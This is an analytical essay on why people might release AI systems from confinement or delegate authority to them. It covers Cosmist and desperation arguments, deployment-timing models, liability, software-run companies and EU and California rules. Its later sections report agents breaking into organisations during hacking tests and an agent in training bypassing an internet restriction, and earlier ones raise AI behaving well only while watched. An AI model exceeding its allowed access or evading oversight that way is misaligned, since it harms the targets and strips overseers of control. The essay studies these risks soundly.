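People may also free an AI without seeking profit or an advantage over rivals. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy briefly discussed two such groups, people facing death and designers who would prefer advanced minds to have more freedom. In his 2016 post on autonomy, Sotala added designers who trust their AI.

### The AI as a prisoner, a child or an heir

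Sotala illustrated the moral motive with David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology who asked in 2012 whether machines could have moral rights. If they can, confining an AI might be wrong for the same reason as locking up an innocent person. Sotala thought a designer might object to confining even an AI that could not suffer, because the designer might come to see it as something like a child and feel that it deserved to act for itself.

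Rights alone do not determine whether an AI should be released. Governments quarantine people who may carry a dangerous disease, even though those people have full rights. Someone could likewise believe that an AI has interests and that confinement harms it, yet keep it confined because of the danger to everyone else.

The recent debate on AI welfare shows that people can care about how an AI is treated without wanting to free it. In 2025 Anthropic began a research program on whether its models' experiences might matter morally, and it later let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The user could start a new conversation immediately, so the model gained no power beyond ending the current one. Concern for welfare can also lead people to ask developers to build fewer such systems, or to stop deleting old ones.

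Other writers have seen intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*, but according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he still wanted laws requiring AGIs to be safe and subservient to human wishes. They write that he expected more efficient robots to squeeze humans out of existence unless governments intervened, and that he also wanted taxes to support people.

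The AI researcher Hugo de Garis used the name "Cosmists" for people who want to build godlike machines even if this puts humanity at risk, and he expected their disagreement with their opponents to end in war. He reasoned that our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so the survival of one planet's inhabitants hardly matters on a cosmic scale. He thought AGIs would be more intelligent than people in every way, and that it would be better if they took our place.

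The philosopher Eric Dietrich drew a similar conclusion from human wrongdoing. People harm other species, and he thought evolution had disposed them to hurt one another too, for example through child abuse, rape and racism. He therefore thought human extinction would not matter as long as the machines carried on only humanity's good side.

De Garis's argument assumes that more intelligence means more value. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied, citing Nick Bostrom, that a highly intelligent civilization might not be conscious at all, and that it might have no use for humour, love, friendship or art, which people value because of how they evolved. Bostrom also argued that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The appeal to cosmic scale has another weakness, because if events on one planet are too small to matter, then so is the replacement of its inhabitants by machines,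 unless the machines spread much further than people would.

Dietrich's condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because somebody would have to build machines with only humanity's good side. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that anyone who could preserve what is valuable about humanity should be able to do it without everyone now alive having to die.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He suggested that people could choose to regard such AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Sotala imagined a designer with a similar attitude, but Sutton was making a prediction and recommending how to feel about it. Someone can accept the prediction and share the feeling, yet still want to hand over power slowly or know much more about the successors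 first.

### A guardian cannot work from inside a box

Some people would free an AI to protect humanity. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, asked in the title of a 2012 article whether humanity should build "a global AI nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better. The singularity is the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the idea of an AI nanny alongside other proposals for global surveillance. Goertzel and a co-author also considered a network of AGIs that would police other AGIs and stop any from suddenly gaining too much power.

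Goertzel's reason for releasing an AI was caution. If AGI is easy to develop in secret, human inspectors may miss a dangerous project that a tireless AI guardian would find. To stop the project, the guardian would need access to the world's communications and some means of intervening, which an AI confined to answering questions does not have. Someone who takes the danger of AGI very seriously could therefore have a stronger reason to release an AI than someone who has never thought about the danger.

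Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that AGIs can police one another usefully only if most of them have goals compatible with ours. Whoever builds the guardian must therefore already know how to make a safe AGI, and a better box would not remove that requirement.

Mark Waser, another AGI researcher, thought that sufficiently intelligent minds would become altruistic and cooperative, partly for game-theoretic reasons. He proposed letting an AGI form its own goals, provided only that it cooperate with others, leave them free to pursue their own goals, and not force anyone into a life they would reject. If Waser is right, strict control of an advanced AI is largely unnecessary.

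Game theory favors honest trade when both sides need each other. Suppose trade with people earns an AGI 10 units a year, and cheating them would earn it 50 units at once but end the trade. If it expects the trade to last longer than five years, it gains more by trading honestly. Now suppose the AGI becomes powerful enough to take everything people own, worth 10,000 units, and to make for itself whatever they used to supply. It would need 1,000 years of honest trade to earn as much.

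Sotala and Yampolskiy made the same objection without the numbers. They argued that cooperation benefits parties of roughly equal power, and that even then a party can gain more by appearing cooperative and cheating when nobody will notice. They cited psychological research in which people who felt powerful placed less value on those with less power and saw them as objects to manipulate. An AGI might differ from humans, but Waser's argument was about intelligent minds in general, so humans, who often behave otherwise, are a fair counterexample.

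### "Ours is safe"

Trust is the most ordinary motive for releasing an AI, because it requires no unusual beliefs. A developer who releases any software has decided that it is safe enough. In his 2018 summary, Sotala divided this trust into confidence that the AI is too weak to do serious harm and confidence that it has the right values.

Sotala observed that AI researchers in 2016 used no confinement at all and connected many systems directly to the internet, because they reasonably believed that general intelligence was far off. He hoped that safeguards would appear as systems became more general, and thought this would depend on each research group's safety culture. But a team that correctly judges its first nine versions to be weak can get used to being right and release the tenth in the same way. Developers now routinely give their models web access and let them run code, so many systems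 are not confined to begin with.

Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about a project that reached AGI unexpectedly and had therefore never invested in security. They suggested developing confinement software that any team could install cheaply, but warned that this might backfire, since a team could run the basic software and conclude that it had done its duty.

A team may agree that AGI is dangerous in general but trust its own AI's values and consider it an exception. Sotala wrote that researchers might believe "correctly or incorrectly" that their AI shared human values. Those researchers may be unable to tell whether they are right.

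Suppose developers build 90 safe systems and 10 dangerous ones. Their tests pass all the safe systems and catch eight of the dangerous ones, so they release 92 systems, two of them dangerous. The teams behind those two saw the same test results as the teams behind the other 90 and were just as sincere.

People acting on trust free safe AIs as readily as dangerous ones, so a release on trust is not in itself a failure. Keeping all 92 systems confined would prevent two disasters but also lose whatever good the other 90 could do. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the disasters are. The benefits of 90 good systems may easily outweigh a financial loss, but a 2 percent error rate is far too high if a dangerous system could kill everyone.

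Better tests reduce the error rate, but they also make people more willing to release an AI. An AI that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Sotala and Yampolskiy raised the possibility that an AI with the wrong goals would behave correctly as long as people were still training and watching it. Behavioural tests are least informative about that kind of AI, and a perfect score could make its developers overconfident.

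### A 1 percent chance or a 10 percent chance

In 2012 the economist James Miller described people who would free an AI even though they believed it was dangerous. Someone dying of an illness, or on the losing side of a war, might choose even a small chance of being saved by the AI over almost certain death. As Sotala reports the argument, this choice is rational as long as they mainly value their own survival.

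Suppose a man with a terminal illness has a 1 percent chance of surviving the year, and he controls a confined AGI. He believes that if he frees it, it has a 10 percent chance of curing him and doing no harm, and a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. By his estimate, releasing it would make him ten times as likely to survive.

The same decision cuts the other 8 billion people's chance of survival from near certainty to 10 percent. On average, it causes 7.2 billion deaths to raise his own chance of survival by 9 percentage points, so his choice makes sense only if he ignores the risk to almost everyone else.

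The dying man would have to be extraordinarily selfish to free the AI even if it were much safer. Suppose freeing it still raises his chance of survival by nine percentage points, and he values a stranger's life at one millionth of his own. That gain is worth 90,000 strangers' lives to him, so he should refuse if the chance that the AI kills all 8 billion people is above about 1 in 90,000. Most dying people also have children or friends whose lives they value at far more than a millionth of their own.

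A losing state is a more serious case because more lives are at stake. If an enemy is about to exterminate a country of 50 million people, a gain of nine percentage points would save 4.5 million lives on average. Leaders who cared equally about everyone on Earth could then accept a risk of up to about 1 in 1,800 that the AI would kill everyone. But defeat rarely means extermination. Leaders who expect the victors to execute them are closest to Miller's dying man, but they would probably need engineers to free the AI, and those engineers might expect to survive a surrender.

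A government can accept more risk than is good for everyone even when it isn't losing a war. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the dangers an AGI could protect people from, such as nuclear war, with the danger of deploying it. Waiting to deploy the AGI leaves people exposed to the other dangers for longer but gives researchers time to make it safer.

Call the yearly risk from other dangers m, and suppose that research reduces the deployment risk at a yearly rate of s. The best time to deploy is when the remaining deployment risk has fallen to:

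m/(m + s)

If humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year and s is 10 percent, people should wait to deploy until the deployment risk is about 1 percent. A government that cares about its own survival will instead base the decision on its own risk of being destroyed, which is higher. If it thinks that risk is 1 percent each year, it will deploy when the deployment risk is about 9 percent.

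Because of the gap between 1 and 9 percent, publishing safety research can increase the danger. Suppose the deployment risk is 15 percent and researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 5 percent. A government that would have waited at 15 percent now deploys, although humanity would do better if it waited. The model assumes that a successful AGI removes the other dangers, which a frightened government might believe too easily.

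### When everyone is the patient

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) extended the desperation argument to everyone alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom compared launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejected the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

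In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

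Unlike Miller's dying man, Bostrom counts both the risk and the benefit to every living person, so nobody is sacrificed for a stranger. But a gamble can look good on average even if few people would take it. With a 90 percent risk that everyone dies at once, average remaining life expectancy is still 140 years, more than three times what it is now. The calculation also leaves out the people who would have lived in later centuries.

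Bostrom knew the simple model omitted a great deal. His later models account for safety research and for people who value near years more than distant ones. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A reply defending the paper on LessWrong, in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, concedes that the paper's focus on existing people is one part of a fuller view, not a stance to endorse all things considered.

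The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he also worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) proposed making people less desperate by funding experiments to rejuvenate middle-aged mice. He argued that this would reduce the risks from AI, because people who expect ordinary medicine to give them more healthy years have less reason to gamble on a superintelligence. Wood works part-time for the organization behind the experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The idea is cheap to try, but results in mice may do little to reassure someone with a year to live.

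### Why rare motives may matter

Few AI developers are Cosmists, and few dying people control an AGI, but if many groups could release a dangerous AI, only one of them has to do it. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one group does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this can happen even if everyone means well. In their model, each group estimates an action's value to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, any group that acts has overestimated its value, and the more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate it enough to act. When the harm is as large as the typical error, a single group has about a 16 percent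 chance of acting. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent.

The model fits Goertzel's guardian and developers who trust their AI. If five laboratories judge whether similar AIs are safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The model does not cover Miller's dying man, or the criminals and terrorists whom Sotala also listed in 2018, because they are not trying to serve the common good. They still add to the number of people who might free an AI.

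Bostrom and colleagues proposed that groups in this position should hold back more than their own judgment suggests. A laboratory could ask why all the others had decided against release, and treat their caution as evidence that it had missed something. Groups could also vote and follow the majority. In 1974, biologists similarly agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. But a vote will not stop a group that has decided to go ahead regardless.

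Deferring to the majority has costs too. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. They conceded that deferring to the majority might not have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to challenge their case. But history is a better guide to mistakes that people can survive and correct. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Freeing an AI that could resist correction would be more like importing the rabbits than leaking the papers.

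The 64 percent figure is probably still too high for this purpose. Only a few organizations can build the most capable systems, and with four groups instead of 20, the chance falls to 19 percent. Their choices are also not independent, since they read the same research, use similar tests and hire one another's staff. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a mistaken safety argument becomes popular, that it would then have a 50 percent chance of persuading each group, and that no group would release an AI otherwise. Each of the 20 groups still has a 5 percent chance of releasing one, but the chance that at least one does is only about 10 percent. If any did, though, about ten groups would probably do it at once.

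Counting organizations may also miss some of the people who could act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, most members of a scientific team want to keep a dangerous discovery secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. If 200 employees of an AI company could each copy and release its model, and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one of them would.

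## Would liability, institutions and the wish for control hold delegation back?

Most delegation to AI systems is legal and open, but several writers of the 2010s still expected it to be limited. Lawyers pointed to liability for a machine's mistakes, other writers trusted institutions to keep authority with people, and psychologists found that people often dislike leaving a decision to an algorithm.

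### Paying for a machine's mistakes

A company that must compensate everyone its AI harms has a reason to keep a person in charge, as long as that person saves it more in compensation than she costs to employ. Sotala accepted this in 2016, writing that the danger of a malfunction "limits the extent to which major, established companies might adopt AI-based control."

Legal scholars were already discussing who should pay for accidents. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, thought existing product liability law could handle most driverless car accidents, because a court could usually trace the failure to a company. The court might not need to know what had gone wrong. Engineers never found a specific defect behind reports that Toyota cars accelerated on their own, but Toyota still paid $1.3 billion to settle owners' claims for economic loss.

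Vladeck was more concerned about rare accidents that nobody could explain. Suppose a car's designers instruct it to avoid hitting people at all costs, but it brakes gently and hits a pedestrian. No part has failed, and the pedestrian would struggle to prove that a better design was possible. He proposed strict liability for such cases, so that the companies behind the car would pay even if they had done nothing wrong.

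Strict liability of this kind would hardly slow automation. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars and expects 50 unexplained accidents that cost $200,000 each, it can cover them by adding $100 to the price of each car. Vladeck wanted companies to spread the cost this way and argued that "a predictable liability regime may better spur innovation" than an unpredictable search for fault.

Liability can also give a company a reason to take control away from people. Vladeck observed that designers of driverless cars might want to discourage drivers from intervening, because a driver may not have checked the blind spots and reacts more slowly than the car. A company that pays for every accident wants as few as possible, whoever is in control. Liability therefore gives it a reason to keep people in control only while they make fewer costly mistakes than the machine.

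Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubted that courts could manage a fast-changing technology, because they act only after someone is hurt and then concentrate on that one failure. He also thought liability could discourage companies too much. If courts applied strict liability to a product, he wrote, "some companies may completely withdraw from the affected industry".

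He proposed a government agency that would test AI systems and certify the safe ones. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies that had developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. The agency would publish its standards, which might include mechanisms for human control, and it could require developers to keep a system off networked computers during testing. The scheme would have given companies a financial reason to confine an AI at first and keep it controllable later, but Congress never enacted it.

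### Companies with little to lose

Sotala answered his own concession by arguing that the risk of a malfunction gives start-ups an incentive to try autonomous AI, because they can use it to overtake larger companies that hold back. Limited liability strengthens this incentive, because the owners of a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes normally lose only what they invested.

Suppose an AI manager would earn a company an extra $200,000 a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year. A company worth $10 billion would have to pay for all of it, so it keeps its human managers. A start-up worth $1 million can lose only that, so its expected loss is 1 percent of $1 million, or $10,000, and it comes out $190,000 ahead by delegating. If p is the chance of the accident, a company that considers only its own money delegates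 when:

extra profit > p × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

For the start-up, it makes no difference whether the accident would cost $5 million or $5 billion.

Lawmakers can correct this by requiring insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 million would charge the start-up at least $5 million a year, and the AI manager would no longer be worth having. Scherer's rule for uncertified systems would also help. Victims could sue the large developer that had supplied the AI, which would give the developer a reason to restrict what its customers did with it. He also wanted a fund to compensate people harmed by certified systems if the companies responsible were insolvent, but this would not make a start-up more careful.

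Small companies were not ahead in McKinsey's 2026 survey. This may be because most agents still do work where even a bad mistake would cost less than a small company is worth, so limited liability makes no difference yet.

People also let AI systems manage large sums before anyone has settled who is liable for losses. The Prindle Institute's *Establishing Liability in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the entrepreneur Li Kin-kan let an AI system called K1 manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was his own and the rest was borrowed through Citigroup. When K1 lost money, Li sued the man who had persuaded him to use it, for exaggerating what it could do. Li may have been more willing to take the risk because he could hope to recover a loss from someone else.

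### A company run by software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already allowed software to run a company with no person above it. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose "operating agreement" is a contract about how the company will run. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, reasoned that if a contract can direct a company, and a contract can refer to the output of a program, then a program can direct a company. The steps are:

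1. A person registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She enters into an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The company might rent out online storage. It could own servers, sign contracts with customers and sue those who did not pay, all on the program's instructions. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes this as a way for anyone to confer legal personhood on an algorithm. Strictly, the legal person is the company, which the program controls.

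*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) extended the argument to most kinds of company in most countries. Some countries forbid companies without owners, but Sotala, drawing on LoPucki, noted that companies could get around this by owning one another, with A owning B, B owning C, and C owning A. LoPucki thought governments could hardly prevent this, because they often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can quickly move to a place with looser rules. Governments also compete for registrations, so each has a reason to keep its rules loose.

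In a 2018 legal newspaper article, also titled *Algorithmic entities*, LoPucki wrote that legal scholars agreed that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation. This overstated the agreement, since Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, was still answering critics who expected courts to find a way to stop such companies, perhaps because judges would fear a robot takeover or believe that law exists to promote human rights.

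The statutes are ambiguous about whether an LLC can keep operating without members. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that a uniform act written as a model for American states lets an LLC without members continue for 90 days. It argues that a legislature that wanted to forbid such companies would have required them to dissolve after 90 days. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement specifies, so a founder could try specifying a thousand years. But these periods may be meant only to give a dead owner's family time to sort out the business, and a judge could interpret them that way.

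On an Oxford University law blog, Bayern (2019) gave a good answer to the idea that requiring companies to have a member would solve the problem. He asked whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. He added that American states generally accept the internal rules of companies registered elsewhere, so one permissive state could be enough.

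Such a company would still have trouble opening an American bank account, because banks normally ask for the name of a person who controls the business. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that software can hold and spend Bitcoin without a bank, though a supplier or landlord may not accept it.

The bigger problem for the economic argument is that a founder who withdraws also gives up her share of the profits. In his chapter, Sotala imagined an entrepreneur who gives several AI systems a company and some money each, risking only that money in return for whatever the companies earn. But to collect the earnings, she would have to remain an owner or lend the companies the money instead of giving it. A company with no members therefore suits someone who wants to free an AI on principle better than someone who wants to get rich.

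A company owned by people and run by an AI makes more commercial sense. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for it, the "A-corp", partly so that victims can trace an AI's actions to a human owner. But it notes that many states do not require an LLC to disclose its owners. The US Treasury began collecting the names of small companies' owners in 2024, then exempted domestic companies in March 2025. That exemption supports LoPucki's claim that governments do not know who controls the companies they register.

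### Who has authority in practice?

Blay Whitby objected that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority, so there is little reason to expect intelligent machines to gain it. For example, presidents are seldom the cleverest people in their countries.

But presidents take advice from clever people. Suppose a finance minister has 40 officials who calculate what a change to state pensions would cost. They disagree, and if she distrusts one, she can ask another. An AI then takes over the calculations, and the officials leave. The minister still signs every decision, and no law has changed, but nobody in the ministry can now calculate an alternative to the AI's figure. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted this kind of reliance as power. They also noted that an AI could be copied and that the copies could coordinate better than people, so asking a second copy might not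 give her an independent opinion.

Whitby's point still applies to decisions that depend more on values than on calculation. The minister can decide without an AI whether pensioners deserve more money than schools, and she loses authority over that choice only if she starts to treat it as a technical question.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that people could live safely with powerful AIs under a shared system of law, even if the AIs had different values. He did not predict that people would refuse to delegate. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he held that people should mainly care that AIs are law-abiding enough to respect human property. Younger workers could join together and take retired people's wealth but don't, and AIs might similarly let humanity "retire".

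The comparison with retirement is imperfect because workers expect to grow old themselves, while an AI would never become human. Sotala and Yampolskiy compared people with Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million by 1924 because engines had made many horses' work worth less than their feed. They added that an AI could ruin people without breaking the law, for example by persuading them to make one bad trade after another.

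Laws can also change. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. Hanson's proposal is most convincing while people still write and enforce the laws. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that it would eventually need AIs to enforce them, and somebody would first have to make those AIs safe.

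The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should not describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do, because "robots are fully owned by us." In a 2017 article with two lawyers, she warned that companies could use legal personhood for AI to avoid liability.

Air Canada later tried something similar. Its chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the company argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the case as a refusal to recognise an AI as separate from its owner, and notes that no AI has yet received legal personhood.

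Bryson's rule has held, and it is useful because it prevents a company from blaming its software and leaving the victim with nobody to sue. But ownership only determines who pays and who may switch the machine off. An owner can still leave the decisions to the machine, as Knight Capital did with the trading software that ruined it.

### Do people distrust algorithms?

People might also refuse to delegate because they distrust machines or want to decide for themselves. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), a set of five experiments. In some, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, and in others they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and chose whether to base it on a statistical model's predictions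 or a person's, usually their own.

Participants who had seen the model make predictions, including mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform them. This reluctance cost them money, because human predictions had more error than the model's: 15 to 29 percent more in predictions about the students and 90 to 97 percent more in predictions about airline passengers.

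In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers looked for a remedy. Participants predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 1 to 100. They learned that a model's predictions were wrong by 17.5 points on average, then chose whether to use it. The groups differed in how far they could change its predictions:

| What participants could change | Share who chose the model |
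|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Any 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 points | 76% |

In a second experiment, the researchers let people adjust each prediction by up to 10, 5 or 2 points. About 70 percent of each group chose the model, compared with 47 percent of those who could change nothing. Two points is small next to the model's typical error of 17.5, so participants seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about having much influence over it.

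Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite of aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

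weight given to advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's.

Differences between the experiments explain most of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants did not find out whether the algorithm was right, while Dietvorst's most reluctant participants had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the weight experiment also made the final guess themselves, whereas those in the 2015 experiments had to accept the model's predictions unchanged or reject them. Finally, Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own.

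If this holds outside the laboratory, aversion will protect some jobs much better than others. A chief executive who replaces her claims department with an AI is comparing it with other people, so she may feel little reluctance. She should feel more reluctant to let an AI replace her own judgment about which company to buy. This fits Drexler's expectation that senior decision-makers would keep their authority.

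Experience does not necessarily make people better at judging when to trust an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than ordinary participants did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate. Such professionals may resist delegation for longer, but an organization that measures accuracy will eventually notice that their resistance reduces it.

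The 2018 experiments also suggest that a company can easily overcome resistance by letting employees make small adjustments to the AI's decisions. Most employees may then accept the AI. This was beneficial in the experiments, because people who used the model predicted better. But it means that people's wish for control can be satisfied even when they can change almost nothing.

### The brakes in 2025 and 2026

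European law has restricted automated decisions since the 1990s. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the earlier rule in 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender could try to avoid this by having an employee sign off on whatever a credit score implies. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Courts can therefore consider how a decision was actually made, not just who had the formal authority to make it.

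The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. It requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing them must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although training people about this bias reduced only some of the errors in Skitka's experiments.

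Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay, and the European Commission later argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment moved the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some systems. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, so this check on delegation has not yet applied. For at least 16 months, companies avoid the cost of human oversight, and people who apply for jobs or loans go without the protection.

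In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar rule in October 2025. Such a ban takes little time to obey. If a company fires 500 people a year and a manager spends half an hour on each case, the work takes 250 hours, and almost any dismissal can wait half an hour. Competition therefore gives companies little reason to break the rule. But managers may approve whatever the AI recommends, which may satisfy a ban on decisions by AI "alone" without changing who is fired.

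In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that the risk to people grows with the control they give up. They ranked systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code without human limits. They recommended against building systems at the top level and wanted people to remain able to intervene.

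Developers kept building agents that write and run their own code, and these became ordinary products, although many still needed permission for some actions. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities.

That attack led to the clearest examples of companies restraining themselves. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organizations during tests, halted outside tests of hacking ability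 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

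These pauses count against the strongest version of the competitive argument, that a company cannot survive if it takes autonomy away from its AI. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a major release while its rivals kept working, and no law required it to. It may have been protecting itself from lawsuits and regulators as well as the public from harm, but liability is meant to give companies that self-interested reason to be careful.

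The pauses were a weaker safeguard. They began only after agents had got out of control, and the August ones lasted weeks. OpenAI's September pause covered only its most capable models, so customers could keep giving tools to its other models. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume.

A company's stated policy may not predict what it will do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer promise to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Six months later it paused some of its riskiest work anyway.

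## Why could people not take the power back?

The arguments of the 2010s are much weaker if people can always take back what they delegate, because each delegation is then only an experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some of their agents' work for weeks in 2026, and both companies carried on. They might find a pause much harder after twenty years in which agents had done most of the engineering and nobody had learned to do it without them.

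Early writers said less about why people could not take the power back than about any other step in the argument. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that over time "it would become ever more difficult to replace the AGIs", even if the AGIs stopped being subservient. This idea was much older than their paper, and they hardly explained why replacement would become harder.

### Warnings about dependence before the 2010s

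In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He ended by calling on people to destroy every machine immediately. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

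In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) explained that an off switch might not be enough, because a person has to know that a machine needs stopping to stop it in time. He compared not knowing to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The owner of an automated bottle factory, for example, might set it to produce as much as possible and go bankrupt from unsold stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In a later book, quoted by The Marginalian (2019), Wiener warned that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on people.

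The factory example explains why people may act too late, but the bankrupt owner can still switch off his machines, so it doesn't explain why people might be unable to act at all.

The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a fuller account of why people could not take the power back. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without deliberately handing over all their power or machines seizing it. Eventually society would become too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

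Kaczynski's test for losing control, like Butler's, is too broad because it counts any machine that people could not survive without. Roughly half the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, so closing every fertilizer factory would starve billions of people. But people still control the factories, since they decide what the factories make, who owns them and how much they may pollute. Depending on a machine is dangerous mainly when people can no longer change what it does.

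### Four obstacles to taking control back

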